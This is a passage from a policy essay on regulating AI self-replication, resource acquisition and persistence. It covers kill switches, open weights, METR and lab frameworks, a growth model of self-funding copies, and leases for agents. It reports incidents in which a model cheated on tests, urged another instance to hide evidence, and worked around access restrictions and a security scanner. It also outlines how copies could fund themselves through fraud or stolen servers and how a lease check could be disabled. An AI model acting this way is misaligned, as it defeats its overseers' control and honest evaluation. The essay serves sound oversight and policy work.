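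Copies abroad are a bigger problem for governments than for companies. Google can stop its own replicas in another country with the same software that started them, but a British minister has no authority over a data centre in Virginia. A critic quoted by Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, thinks a British kill switch would not protect Britain from superintelligence created in the United States. Mark Boost, who runs a British cloud company, supports the emergency powers but argues in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that Britain relies too heavily on foreign providers. Britain does depend on them, although his company would gain if customers agreed with him.

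For these reasons, a national switch is unlikely to stop every dangerous model, but that is a weak argument for having no switch. A minister who could shut down copies in Britain would still be better placed than one who couldn't. A law that required a company to shut down its copies wherever they ran would partly avoid the problem. It would fail if a foreign government seized the machines or forbade the shutdown, so the company should have to consider that risk before putting copies in a country.

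Some customers, such as banks and armies, run a developer's model on their own servers, sometimes with no connection to the internet. The developer may know about the copy and have a contract that lets it demand a shutdown, but the customer has to carry it out. It would make sense to name the customer as accountable for that copy and to require the developer to keep a record of who has one, because otherwise each could assume that the other was able to shut it down.

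Fine-tuned models create a similar gap. According to JD Supra's *Proposed California AI Law SB 1047*, someone who modified a covered model became its "developer" under the bill only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. If a company had spent $9 million on fine-tuning and run the result on its own servers, it would have had no duties under the bill, and the original developer's shutdown duty would not have applied to a copy it did not control, so nobody would have been required to be able to shut that model down. Fine-tuning also makes an inventory harder to check. Investigators can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, but changing a single weight produces a different fingerprint.

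An operator may also have a working switch but be unwilling to use it because other people depend on the model. SB 1047 told developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, and the American bill could make them move dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version is a safe replacement only if it doesn't have the same fault. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, a November 2026 opinion piece by an executive at a software company, argues that large organisations run thousands of connected models and agents, so shutting everything down to stop one agent could do more damage than the agent. It recommends that operators be able to revoke a single system's access without affecting the rest. This is sensible when an agent misbehaves in a known place, but it isn't enough if the agent has already made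 a copy that uses different passwords.

### Should open-weight models be exempt?

A developer that publishes a model's weights immediately and permanently fails the control test. A strict ban based on control would therefore prohibit publishing weights, even for a model that nobody could get to copy itself.

Supporters of an exemption think this would sacrifice too much for a small gain. People can study, modify and run open-weight models without depending on the company that made them or sending it their data. Much of the evidence about self-replication also exists because researchers at Fudan and Palisade could download weights and experiment with them. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, writing in *Fortune* in August 2024, argued that SB 1047's kill switch would make programmers hesitate to build on a model that somebody might later turn off. By then the kill switch requirement covered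 only copies under the developer's control, so her objection applied better to earlier drafts, but it would apply fully to a strict control test. Such a test also wouldn't affect models already on people's computers, and developers in other countries could keep publishing new ones.

Opponents of an exemption for open weights can point to the same experiments, because every model that copied its own weights in the published tests was an open-weight model. The exemption would cover all the models that have demonstrably done what the ban is meant to prevent. It would also reward developers for giving up control. A company that kept its model on its own servers would need inventories, drills and two ways of stopping every copy, but it could avoid these requirements by publishing the weights. If a released model turns out to be dangerous, nobody can withdraw it, whereas a company can switch off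 a closed model and fix it.

The American bill would largely exempt open weights in practice. By Anadolu's account, it would cover companies that operate a system and offer it to outside users as an online service, so a company that only published weights would not qualify. Britain's October clause may cover some open-weight developers. Smith writes that if an energy company or data centre used a product built on an open-weight model, the model's developer could be covered as a critical supplier. The government could then demand tests from the developer, but neither the government nor the developer could recall the weights.

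The opponents are right that a blanket exemption would leave too much out, but a duty that no publisher can meet would in effect ban publishing. It would be more honest to decide before release whether a model is safe to publish, assuming that nobody will ever be able to stop all its copies. Most of today's small models probably are. After release, the duty to stop copies could fall on whoever runs them. For instance, the platform in Nixon and colleagues' study could stop every copy of DeepSeek on its own machines, though not copies elsewhere.

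"Every copy" would then mean every copy that an operator or its agents had started, rather than every file with the same weights. A hobbyist with two computers can meet this duty as easily as a company with a thousand servers. The duty would not help with a copy on a machine whose owner doesn't know about it, or with one run by a criminal who doesn't intend to switch it off. Such a copy would still need a powerful enough machine, and either a way to pay for it or an owner who didn't notice.

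## Is the danger in copying, or in acquiring resources?

A copy on a rented server stops when nobody pays the bill, and a copy on a hijacked server stops when the owner finds it and wipes the machine. One influential view is therefore that copying matters only when a system can also pay for, steal or otherwise obtain what it needs to keep running, and can adapt when people try to stop it. A ban based on this view would forbid an AI system to acquire resources for its own continued operation, and would include few rules about copying itself.

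Such a ban handles several earlier cases well. The hypothetical company's autoscaler loads its 80 replicas onto machines that the company pays for, so the ban needs no exception for it. The systems in the Fudan tests copied themselves onto machines that researchers had given them, so they would not violate the ban. But if a fraudster set an open-weight model to multiply on rented servers, with all the necessary permissions, the model would violate the ban once it began to earn the money for its own rent.

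### What the definitions require

The idea grew out of METR's 2023 work on autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). Few of the tasks METR published that year concerned replication, so copying was a fairly small part of the idea from the start. In November 2024, METR researchers Clymer, Wijk and Barnes described the danger under the name "rogue replication".

A year later, in an evaluation of OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR defined rogue replication as the ability to "acquire, maintain, and evade shutdown of the resources they need to operate independently" from humans. Despite the name, this definition doesn't mention copies. A single system that paid for its own computing resources and evaded every attempt to shut it down would meet the definition without copying itself. Copies running on their developer's account would not meet it, even if there were a thousand of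 them.

Acquiring a server, maintaining it and evading shutdown are different kinds of work. To acquire a server, a system needs money and an account, or a way to break in. To maintain it, the system has to pay the bills and repair faults. Evading shutdown is probably the hardest, because opponents are looking for the system and learn from its mistakes. A program can retry a coding task after a crash, but it can't reuse a false identity that a bank has exposed.

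The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, included a similar idea in its list of ability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without extra protection. A model would reach "Autonomy level 1" if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to "run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents". The main worry was scale, because a model that pays for its own copies does not face the limits that hold back a criminal with little money. The framework counted any ability that a model would gain from foreseeable fine-tuning or scaffolding, while the Beijing statement left unclear whether such abilities count. But the word "rents" is too narrow for a ban, because it would not literally cover the Palisade agents, which broke into the servers they used.

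OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the most conditions. To be capable of ARA, a model must be able to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources to maintain and expand its operations, and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The definition applies whether or not a person ordered or permitted the model's actions.

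The definition also excludes cases in which the model uses other abilities that OpenAI tracks separately, such as hacking. This is sensible for a company that wants to avoid assessing the same danger twice. In a statute, the exclusion would be a loophole, since a defendant could argue that the ban did not apply because the model had stolen its servers by hacking.

| Definition | Must it copy itself? | Must it obtain resources? | Must it resist shutdown? | Must it cause severe harm? |
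|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue replication (2025) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Autonomy level 1 (2024) | Yes | Yes, including rented hardware | Not stated | No |
| ARA (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three describe what a model could do, because they are meant to help a developer or evaluator decide when to worry. A ban on acquiring resources could apply much earlier, when a system obtains its first server.

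### How the companies demoted replication

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), replication was part of a broad category called Model Autonomy. The 2025 version split it into three. Self-improvement remained a "tracked" danger, which OpenAI measures before releasing a model and must guard against once the model crosses a threshold. ARA and the ability to carry out long series of actions without human direction became research categories.

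OpenAI said the threat models for these two were "not yet sufficiently mature". To qualify for tracking, a danger has to be plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what people could do using the tools of 2021. Its harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not say which condition ARA failed. Measurability seems the most likely, because the replication tests depended so much on what researchers supplied. Showing that the harm could be impossible to remedy should have been easiest, because a program that nobody can find is very hard to recall.

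The best argument for the demotion is that a copy hurts nobody just by existing. Harm comes from what the copies do, such as hacking or helping to make weapons, and a company can track those abilities directly. But somebody has to foresee the particular harm, and if nobody does, the copies may already be out of reach when it appears. The argument is therefore fairly strong for a model that stays on its developer's servers, where the developer can correct a mistake by switching it off, but much weaker for a model that could leave.

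Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, required stricter safeguards for a model with "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability". In 2024 the company turned this into a checkpoint, which calls for a closer evaluation but does not by itself trigger the safeguards. The checkpoint's benchmark was tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. METR has since concluded that even a model able to do 20-hour tasks half the time would probably fall short of rogue replication. If that is right, Anthropic's original rule would have required the safeguards long before a model was capable of rogue replication. That may be one reason for the change, although a rule based on "early signs" was presumably meant to take effect early.

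Anthropic changed replication from a trigger for safeguards to a checkpoint before it rewrote its whole policy in 2026, so the change can't have been a mere side effect of the rewrite. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, calls version 3.0 the most significant update yet. The old policy had matched levels of ability to the protections each would require.

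Google also dropped its autonomy level. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), an entry in the AGORA archive of AI policies, summarises the second version as covering misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. The summary doesn't mention autonomy, so the level had probably been removed by February 2025. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research but none for replication, and gives no reason. It does say that security measures also protect against a model "exfiltrating itself", which means sending its own weights out.

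The 2026 version also has a new level called "Stealth and Situational Awareness". A model reaches it when it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. This level doesn't involve money or servers, so it better fits a model that hides inside the company than one that leaves and rents a machine.

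### What METR concluded about particular models

METR mostly uses models' general skill at software work to judge whether they could manage rogue replication. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In November 2025, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to almost six hours.

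The evaluators then estimated how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months by projecting the past growth in time horizons forward. They also assumed that OpenAI might have had equally good models internally 60 days earlier, which lengthened the period of growth. They chose a value near the top of the resulting range, a time horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought that most reasonable versions of this calculation would stay below 20 hours.

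METR considered even that level too low for rogue replication. Agents usually do worse on real-world tasks than on programming tests, and some that could solve hour-long coding problems made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. A system that supported itself through deception would also have to deal with police and fraud investigators. METR therefore found it "very unlikely" that models on the current trend could replicate in this way within six months. It had reached a similar conclusion about GPT-5 that August. The November judgement relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not verified, and the six-month period ended in May 2026.

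In the next evaluation of an OpenAI model, in June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (range 5 to 40), counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours (range 13 to 11,400). METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

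Its summary gives no separate verdict on whether Sol could manage rogue replication. It concludes that the model would not fully automate AI research, and that limited ability still does more than good behaviour to keep current models from causing a catastrophic loss of control. This suggests METR still thought rogue replication was out of reach. But the November 2025 reasoning can't establish that for Sol, because even the strictest way of scoring Sol allows for a time horizon well above 20 hours. Such a time horizon wouldn't show that Sol could survive on its own either, since METR had called 20 hours too low without saying how many would be enough.

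The cheating also makes the strictest figure hard to apply here. That figure counts exploits as failures, which is right for measuring honest programming, but skill at exploits would help a system that has to get past a bank's identity checks.

### How fast could self-funding copies multiply?

A simple model with invented figures shows how money affects growth. Suppose each copy earns $450 a day, from honest online work or from fraud, and spends $384 a day renting eight GPUs at $2 an hour each. Setting up another copy costs $500, and people find and stop 2 per cent of the copies each day.

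If the copies spend all their profit on making more copies, the daily growth rate is the profit per copy divided by the cost of setting one up, minus the share stopped:

(450 − 384) / 500 − 0.02 = 0.112

The number of copies grows by 11.2 per cent a day and doubles about every six and a half days. After 90 days, one copy has become about 14,000.

The population of copies grows if the average copy lasts longer than it takes to save up for another. At a profit of $66 a day, a copy needs 7.6 days to save the $500 that another costs. If people stop 2 per cent of copies a day, the average copy lasts 50 days and pays for between six and seven others. If they stop 15 per cent a day, the average copy lasts less than a week and doesn't quite replace itself, so the population shrinks.

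The table changes one figure at a time.

| Change | Daily growth | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | Doubles in 6.5 days |
| Shutdowns double to 4% a day | 9.2% | Doubles in 8 days |
| Set-up cost doubles to $1,000 | 4.6% | Doubles in 15 days |
| Running cost rises by 10% | 3.5% | Doubles in 20 days |
| Earnings fall by 10% | 2.2% | Doubles in 32 days |
| Shutdowns rise to 15% a day | −1.8% | Halves in 38 days |

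With these figures, doubling the number of copies shut down slows growth less than cutting each copy's earnings by a tenth. Stopping the growth by shutdowns alone would mean removing 13.2 per cent of the copies every day, between six and seven times as many as before. A fall in earnings of about an eighth, to $394, would also stop it. Profit is the small difference between much larger earnings and costs, so a modest change in either has a large effect on it.

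This suggests that banks, payment companies and firms that rent out GPUs could do more against self-funding copies than investigators chasing them one by one. A bank could freeze suspicious payments, and a GPU rental firm could ask new customers for a $500 deposit, which would double the set-up cost while the firm held the money. Neither would need to know how many copies existed or what counted as a copy.

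Steady pressure also works better than a single raid. If the authorities removed 90 per cent of the copies in one day and then went back to stopping 2 per cent, the population would recover in about 22 days. (The survivors might also be harder to find than the ones that were caught, if the copies differed from one another.)

However, this result depends on the profit being thin. If a copy earned $4,500 a day, it could pay for eight more copies every day, and a 10 per cent rise in rents would hardly matter. Growth on that scale would run into other limits, such as the supply of GPUs. Even at $450 a day each, 14,000 copies would need to earn $6.3 million a day, and they would presumably run short of customers or victims long before they covered the world. The model therefore describes the early stage best. If those 14,000 copies lived by fraud, their victims would lose about $2.3 billion a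 year. That is around one per cent of $200 billion, so a law that borrowed OpenAI's threshold for severe harm might still not apply.

Stolen machines change the calculation more. A copy that pays no rent can put all $450 towards the next one, and the population grows by 88 per cent a day. If the next machine is stolen too, the system may not need to buy anything, and the speed of growth depends on how quickly it finds suitable servers. Banks and deposits can't help then, so stopping the spread depends on the machines' owners noticing. A ban on acquisition must therefore cover theft and borrowed access as well as purchases.

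### Agents that buy computing power with permission

An engineer might give an agent $2,000 to spend on GPUs for an experiment. The agent compares prices, rents a server, installs a model, runs the experiment and returns the server. It has acquired resources, and may have used them to run a copy of itself, while doing exactly what the engineer wanted. A flat ban on acquisition would outlaw this, so the law needs a limit below which agents may acquire resources.

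A budget can limit how much an agent spends, with which suppliers and until when, but its size doesn't separate safe agents from dangerous ones. In the growth model, the first copy needs $884 from outside: $500 for setup and $384 for its first day. After that, the copies cover their own costs. The engineer handed over more than twice that $884 for a harmless experiment.

The more important question is whether the agent may spend what it earns. If its budget limits only its losses, an agent that makes a profit never reaches the limit, and all 14,000 copies could come from one budget of $884. A budget should therefore cap total spending, and the agent's earnings should go into an account that only the operator can draw on. An agent that ran an online shop could still earn any amount, but a person would have to release the money for more servers. This would be a nuisance for anyone who wanted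 to build a business that ran without people, but keeping the ability to stop the agent is worth the trouble of topping up a budget once a week.

A spending limit also doesn't cover resources the agent gets for free. Cloud companies offer free trials, universities give away computing time, and an agent may come across a colleague's login. A second limit, set in GPU-hours, would help cover these. At $2 per GPU-hour, the engineer's $2,000 buys 1,000 GPU-hours, and the agent would have to count any free hours against the same total. As with permission to copy, both limits should apply to the agent and all its copies together.

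The definition also has to deal with adaptation, which is harder to put into law because good agents adapt constantly. An agent that switches to a cheaper supplier after a price rise is doing its job. An agent that opens a new account under a different name, after a cloud company closes its first one for suspected fraud, is much closer to what ARA describes. The law could require a person's approval before an agent replaces resources taken away by someone with the right to do so. Companies will sometimes close accounts by mistake, and the agent will then lose a few hours waiting for an answer.

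The limits can't be left entirely to operators, because a fraudster would set a budget of $10 million or let the agent keep its earnings. A legislature could require a permit for budgets above a certain sum and make it an offence to let a system fund itself at any scale. Honest operators would lose little, and prosecutors could prove self-funding from bank records without showing that anyone had intended the system to spread.

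### Copies that don't need to acquire anything

Suppose an agent at an AI company already has access to the company's GPU cluster and uses it to start a second copy of itself that nobody asked for. It has not rented, earned or broken into anything. On a natural reading, it has not acquired anything either, so a ban on acquiring resources would not apply.

This case may be closer to happening than the one with rented servers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the finding that those agents "plausibly" had the skill and a reason to set up a "minimal" rogue deployment, in which a group of agents works by itself without anyone knowing. This doesn't mean that such a group could grow large or survive a determined search. Still, a few months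 earlier METR had thought it very unlikely that models on the current trend could support themselves outside the companies.

The two judgements are compatible because the cluster removes most of the hard steps. The weights, GPUs and electricity are already there, and the developer pays for them. In the growth model, earnings, rent and set-up costs drop out, leaving only the chance of discovery. If a company has 100,000 GPUs, a hidden copy running on eight of them would use 0.008 per cent of the total, which could easily go unnoticed in the accounts.

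METR's more recent *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that companies publish evidence on three subjects: incidents involving their internal agents, whether those agents could do serious harm without getting caught, and how much AI is speeding up their research. The list does not include whether a model could earn enough to cover its own costs outside the company.

A drafter could close the gap by defining acquisition as any use of resources beyond those allocated to the task, whoever owns them. This would cover the hidden copy and the agent that Alibaba found mining cryptocurrency on the company's GPUs. But someone has to decide what is allocated, which brings back the difficulties of authorization. If the instructions let an agent use the cluster "as needed", they arguably allocate the whole cluster to it. The allocation would have to be a specific amount, such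 as 16 GPUs until Friday.

A number helps only if somebody checks it. METR credits OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its internal agents with revealing several incidents involving Sol, including attempts to get another instance to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR is somewhat reassured that OpenAI caught and reported these incidents, but warns that if a future model showed much less of this behaviour, it might have learned to avoid detection. A company that finds no hidden copies should therefore hesitate to conclude that it has none. It would do better to compare the work assigned to each GPU with what the GPU is actually running, because even a copy that costs its maker nothing has to run on some hardware.

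## When does an agent persist beyond its task?

An agent that never copies itself can still cause trouble by failing to stop. If a program keeps trading on a customer's account after the customer has left, no rule about copying applies, because the program has not replicated. A ban meant to keep AI systems under control therefore needs a separate rule for persistence.

For the purposes of a ban, an agent persists beyond its task if it is still running after the point at which it should have stopped, or if something is in place that will start it again. Running for a long time isn't enough, since a web server may run for ten years with everyone's approval. The definition includes restarts because many agents spend most of their time switched off. An agent that checks a price every morning may run for ten seconds and then stop until a scheduler starts it the next day, so an inspector who looked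 at noon wouldn't find it running. Stored files don't count by themselves, because they do nothing until some program loads them.

### Three possible end points

A rule could require an agent to stop when it finishes the task, when its permission expires, or when nobody is supervising it any more. These moments can be months apart. Suppose a woman with an account at an AI company asks its agent to check the price of a camera every morning and tell her when it falls below €500.

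| Date | What happens | What ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | She gives the instruction | Nothing |
| 10 April | She buys the camera in a shop and forgets the agent | Her reason for asking |
| 2 May | She changes her phone number and no longer gets the agent's messages | Supervision |
| 30 June | She closes the account | Permission |
| 15 November | The online price falls to €490 | The task, as she worded it |

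The agent stops on 30 June if the company's software deletes scheduled jobs when it closes an account. Otherwise, the agent runs for another 138 days. A rule based only on the task would allow this because the price has not yet fallen. If the price stayed at €510, the agent could run forever.

A rule based only on permission gives a sensible result here but has the opposite weakness. If the price had fallen in the first week, the agent could have reported the drop and kept checking until 30 June, because nobody had withdrawn its permission. The loss of supervision is the hardest of the three to put a date on, since the agent can't easily tell whether a user has changed her number or is on holiday.

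The best rule is probably to act on whichever end point comes first, with a response that depends on which one it is. An agent that finishes its task could have a few minutes to tidy up, for instance by returning a rented server. An agent whose permission has expired should stop at once and leave the tidying to its operator. An agent whose supervisor is missing should only pause, though the pause could become permanent if nobody returns within a month. The company should be responsible for enforcing these rules, because it can easily look up its closed accounts and it would be absurd to punish someone for forgetting a price alert.

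### Ordinary reasons to keep running

Some tasks need an agent to come back later. *Loops* (Vonk, 2026) retells an example from an engineer at Ramp, a financial technology company. An agent builds an experiment on the company's product and schedules a reminder for itself to check the next day that the versions are reaching balanced groups of users. It then shows the experiment to more people and returns weeks later to propose a change that makes the winning version permanent. The engineer approved the first change to the code, and everything after that ran without him.

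A literal ban on agents arranging their own restarts would prohibit an agent from scheduling its return to an experiment that lasts for weeks. But anyone who orders such an experiment has in effect asked for the later visits too. The same permission would not be implied if someone told an agent to correct a spelling mistake and it scheduled itself to return to the same machine every day. Implied permission is also easier to accept for a return visit than for a copy, because there is still only one agent afterwards. A reasonable rule would let an agent schedule its own return if the task needs it, the return falls before the task's end date, and the operator can see and cancel the entry. Arranging a restart where the operator doesn't look would be prohibited persistence, even if the work was useful.

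Always-on agents may keep running after their users leave. Anthropic offers scheduled tasks that run on its own machines, so they continue when the user's computer is off. Typical uses are reviewing proposed code changes each morning and checking a project's software components every week. A personal agent could similarly sort its user's email for years, and nobody should object. It would become prohibited persistence if the agent continued after the user died or closed the account.

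A task can survive in saved memory, which seems harmless because it is only text. For example, the camera agent might leave a note for its next session to keep watching the price. If the woman opens that session to plan a dinner and the agent resumes the old task, the note has in effect restarted it. Notes about unfinished work should therefore include the original end date, and an agent should ignore them after that date.

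Operators also use software that automatically restarts a program after a crash. This is good practice, and one of METR's 2023 tests asked agents to set up something similar. But such software may treat a deliberate stop as a crash and restart an agent seconds after someone has switched it off. A stop command must therefore also cancel the restart, and an agent that turned automatic restarts back on after its operator had cancelled them would clearly break the rule. Anthropic takes a cautious approach to some repeating tasks in its coding tool, Claude Code. If a crash makes a background task miss its next run, and Claude had been choosing the intervals itself, the task does not resume until the user asks for it.

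Monitoring services have no natural end. A water company might want an agent to watch its pumps for twenty years, and that would become improper only if permission or supervision ended. If the company sold the pumps but the agent still had a working login, or if the alarms went to an employee who had left, the agent would have outlasted its purpose without doing anything new.

### Zittrain's expiry date for agents

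In July 2024 Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, published an article in *The Atlantic* called "We Need to Control AI Agents Now". That October he explained his argument in a podcast, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024). He is uneasy about agents because they choose their own means to a goal, they act outside the chat window, and people can start them and forget them.

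Many services stop when the customer stops paying. Each payment gives the customer a chance to decide whether they still want the service, and the payments can be traced to somebody if the service causes harm. But a person could buy ten years of computing in advance, and the agent would then keep running whether or not its creator was still around. Zittrain gives the example of a modern curse, in which someone with a grudge pays $500 for an agent to make another person miserable wherever they appear online. The harassment would continue even if the person who paid for it forgot the grudge.

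Zittrain compares abandoned agents to space junk, which nobody takes responsibility for and which creates more junk when it collides. The comparison fits agents on prepaid machines that nobody can trace, but it doesn't fit the camera agent very well, because the company that runs that agent can delete it as soon as somebody notices it.

Zittrain's solution comes from the way the internet handles lost data. Data travels in packets that pass from one router to the next, and in a badly configured network a packet could circle forever. Each packet therefore has a limit, called its time to live, on how many hops it can make, and the router where the limit runs out discards it. Zittrain would similarly limit the number of steps an agent can take, after which it would sit idle until a person revived it. A visible label would show the limit, so a website could be wary of an agent allowed a million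 steps. Like a licence plate, the label would also provide a way to reach whoever was behind the agent without revealing their name to everyone. To encourage people to use labels, the law could cap the liability of those who did.

A step limit alone would do little about forgotten agents. If each daily price check counts as one step, a limit of 10,000 steps would let the camera agent run for 27 years, while a busy programming agent might reach it in a day. A rule could combine a step limit, which works better for fast agents, with a calendar date, which works better for slow ones. A more serious weakness is that a step limit may have no independent enforcement. A packet's limit works because other people own the routers that enforce it, but if an agent runs on a server that its creator has rented for ten years, there may be nobody else counting its steps.

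Companies have since adopted parts of this idea. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, requires every grant of autonomy to include a shutdown timer. When the time runs out, the model must stop until someone confirms a new scope of work, and the same limits apply to any subagents. In one example, a model about to book a business trip asks the user to confirm a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline. OpenAI recommends recording such limits, including the latest permitted time, in a form the platform can enforce. A timer that exists only in the model's instructions works only if the model obeys it.

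Claude Code enforces a time limit in its software. A user can have Claude repeat a prompt at intervals during a session, and each repeating task runs one last time and deletes itself seven days after its creation. Anthropic says this limits how long a "forgotten loop" can run. When Claude chooses the intervals, it has to schedule each run in turn. If it neither schedules another run nor ends the loop, the software starts one more run about 20 minutes later, then ends the loop if Claude again schedules nothing. Anthropic directs users who want longer-lasting schedules to other features, including tasks that run on its own machines, so the seven-day limit mostly covers agents on computers that their users are likely to be sitting at.

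Other ideas remain proposals. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses ways to report incidents and to undo what an agent has done. A proposal in AI Frontiers, an online publication, is for agent IDs that would still work if someone cloned an agent or merged it with another. The basic design was evidently still open when Zittrain helped organise two workshops at Harvard in early 2026, nearly two years after his article. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards an Internet Ecosystem for Sane Autonomous Agents* (2026) lists questions for the February workshop, including whether standards for identifying agents could come from industry or regulation. Its *Building the Infrastructure of the Agentic Age* (2026) lists questions for March, including how closely an agent should be tethered to its creator.

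### How a lease works

A lease expires after a short period unless someone outside renews it, so unlike a fixed end date, it can let an agent run for years.

The water company could issue its pump agent a lease that names the agent, its task and its machine, and that expires in 24 hours. A digital signature would reveal any change to the date. Every six hours, the machine's host would request a renewal from the company's lease server. The server would check that the agent was still on the company's list of agents to keep running, and would issue a new 24-hour lease. If the company had removed the agent from the list, the server would refuse, and the host would shut the agent down when the existing lease expired. The host would do the same if the server didn't answer.

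With a lease, an agent that loses contact stops without the operator having to find it first. Under ordinary remote control, it would keep running until a stop command reached it. Leases would help with full shutdown, which otherwise depends on reaching every copy.

A shorter lease stops a lost agent sooner but leaves less time to repair the lease server. In this example, the agent would stop between 18 and 24 hours after losing contact, depending on how recently its lease was renewed, and the server could be down for 18 hours without stopping any agents. With a one-hour lease renewed every 15 minutes, a lost agent would stop much sooner, but an hour-long server fault would stop every agent the company had. For a water company, that shutdown could be more dangerous than a stray agent, so the company would need a simpler alarm system to take over.

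Automatic renewal also keeps forgotten agents running. If nobody takes the camera agent off the list, the server will renew its lease every day indefinitely. A second, longer lease could solve this. It might last three months, and only a person could renew it, after confirming that someone still wants the work done.

The agent must not be able to renew its own lease. In Claude Code, a user who wants a repeating task to last more than seven days has to cancel it and create it again. But Claude has the tools to do both, so it could in principle extend its own task on the sixth day unless something else prevented it.

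Who enforces the lease matters even more.

| Who checks the lease | What happens when it expires | How the agent could continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model, following instructions | The model should stop work | By ignoring or forgetting the instruction |
| Software on a machine the agent controls | The software ends the agent's loop | By disabling the check |
| The cloud company that owns the machine | The company stops the machine | By moving to another machine beforehand |
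| The company that provides a closed model | The company stops answering requests | By switching to another model |

If an agent controls the machine that checks its lease, it can change the machine's clock or remove the check so that the lease never expires. The check therefore has to run somewhere the agent can't reach. This is fairly easy for an agent built on a closed model, because every step depends on the model's provider, which can stop the agent by refusing to answer. An open-weight model on a hijacked server doesn't depend on a provider, so a lease can't stop it. But whoever found the model could at least tell from the lack of a valid lease that it had no permission to run.

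### OpenAI's long-horizon model

There is some evidence that instructions alone are a poor way to limit a long-running model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work autonomously for very long periods. The model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. During limited, monitored use inside the company, it behaved in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had not revealed.

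In one test, the model worked on a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system, but the challenge's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public site. The model followed the challenge's instructions, spending an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions that blocked outside access and then posting its result. Earlier models gave up at this step. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model worked around the scanner and openly explained that it was doing so.

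OpenAI calls this behaviour persistence, meaning that the model kept trying. In both cases the model was still working on its assigned task under supervision, so a rule about running beyond the task would not apply. The model had broken limits on what it could do, but not on how long it could run.

The two problems are related, though. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and a stop date is an instruction usually given at the start. A model that will spend an hour getting past one barrier to finish a job might also try to get past an expiry check. Both are good reasons to put the check outside the model's control.

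Because of incidents like these, OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment. Many safety controls check one action at a time, and the company concluded that a series of actions could lead to something nobody would approve even when each one looked acceptable. It used the failures to write new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and made long sessions easier for users to inspect. It also added a monitor that reviews everything the model has done so far. If the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

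OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and the company judged the missed ones to be low severity. It published no rates, so outsiders can't tell how reliable the monitor is. In one missed case, the model noticed that a computing resource had disappeared and started exploring other machines. Some of these belonged to other employees, and its attempts to access them failed. Nothing suggests the model was trying to keep itself running. But an agent trying to survive a shutdown would also look for another machine after losing one, so a regulator concerned with persistence might consider that miss more serious than OpenAI did.

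OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks. But it could not fully undo what the model had done. Although staff quickly closed the GitHub submission, other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

### What counts as supervision?

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Turkish news agency Anadolu that the defining feature of agents is that they keep working after the human steps away, even to shower or sleep (*As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?*). If "unsupervised" meant that nobody was watching, most agents would be unsupervised every night, and a ban on unsupervised agents would prohibit the main thing people buy them for.

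The strictest kind of supervision is live review, in which a person checks each action before or as it happens. A company can do this for a few important actions, such as starting a server, but not for every action when its agents work several hours for every hour its employees work, as Anthropic's do.

Automated monitoring can cover all the actions and leave people to handle the exceptions. The monitor on Anthropic's internal platform, which blocks about one decision in 47,000, stopped about 21,000 actions in August 2026, or nearly 700 a day. About eleven full-time reviewers could examine them all at five minutes each. A large company could realistically do this, but nobody would see the bad actions that the monitor failed to block. An automated monitor shouldn't count as supervision if its alerts go to an inbox that nobody reads.

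The loosest standard of supervision requires only that someone can later reconstruct what the agent did. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out that enforcers need ways to identify malicious users who cause harm with agents and hold them accountable. Good records make that possible, provided that the agent can't alter them. But records don't stop an agent while it is acting. If they were enough, the camera agent would count as supervised for as long as its log was stored, even if nobody read it.

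A law could instead define supervision by whether anyone responds. An agent would count as supervised if a named person received alerts about it and could stop it within a set time, perhaps a day for an agent that only reads prices and a few minutes for one that can start servers. A regulator could check this by triggering a test alert and timing the response. If nobody answered an alert, the operator's software would have to pause the agent and let its lease expire.

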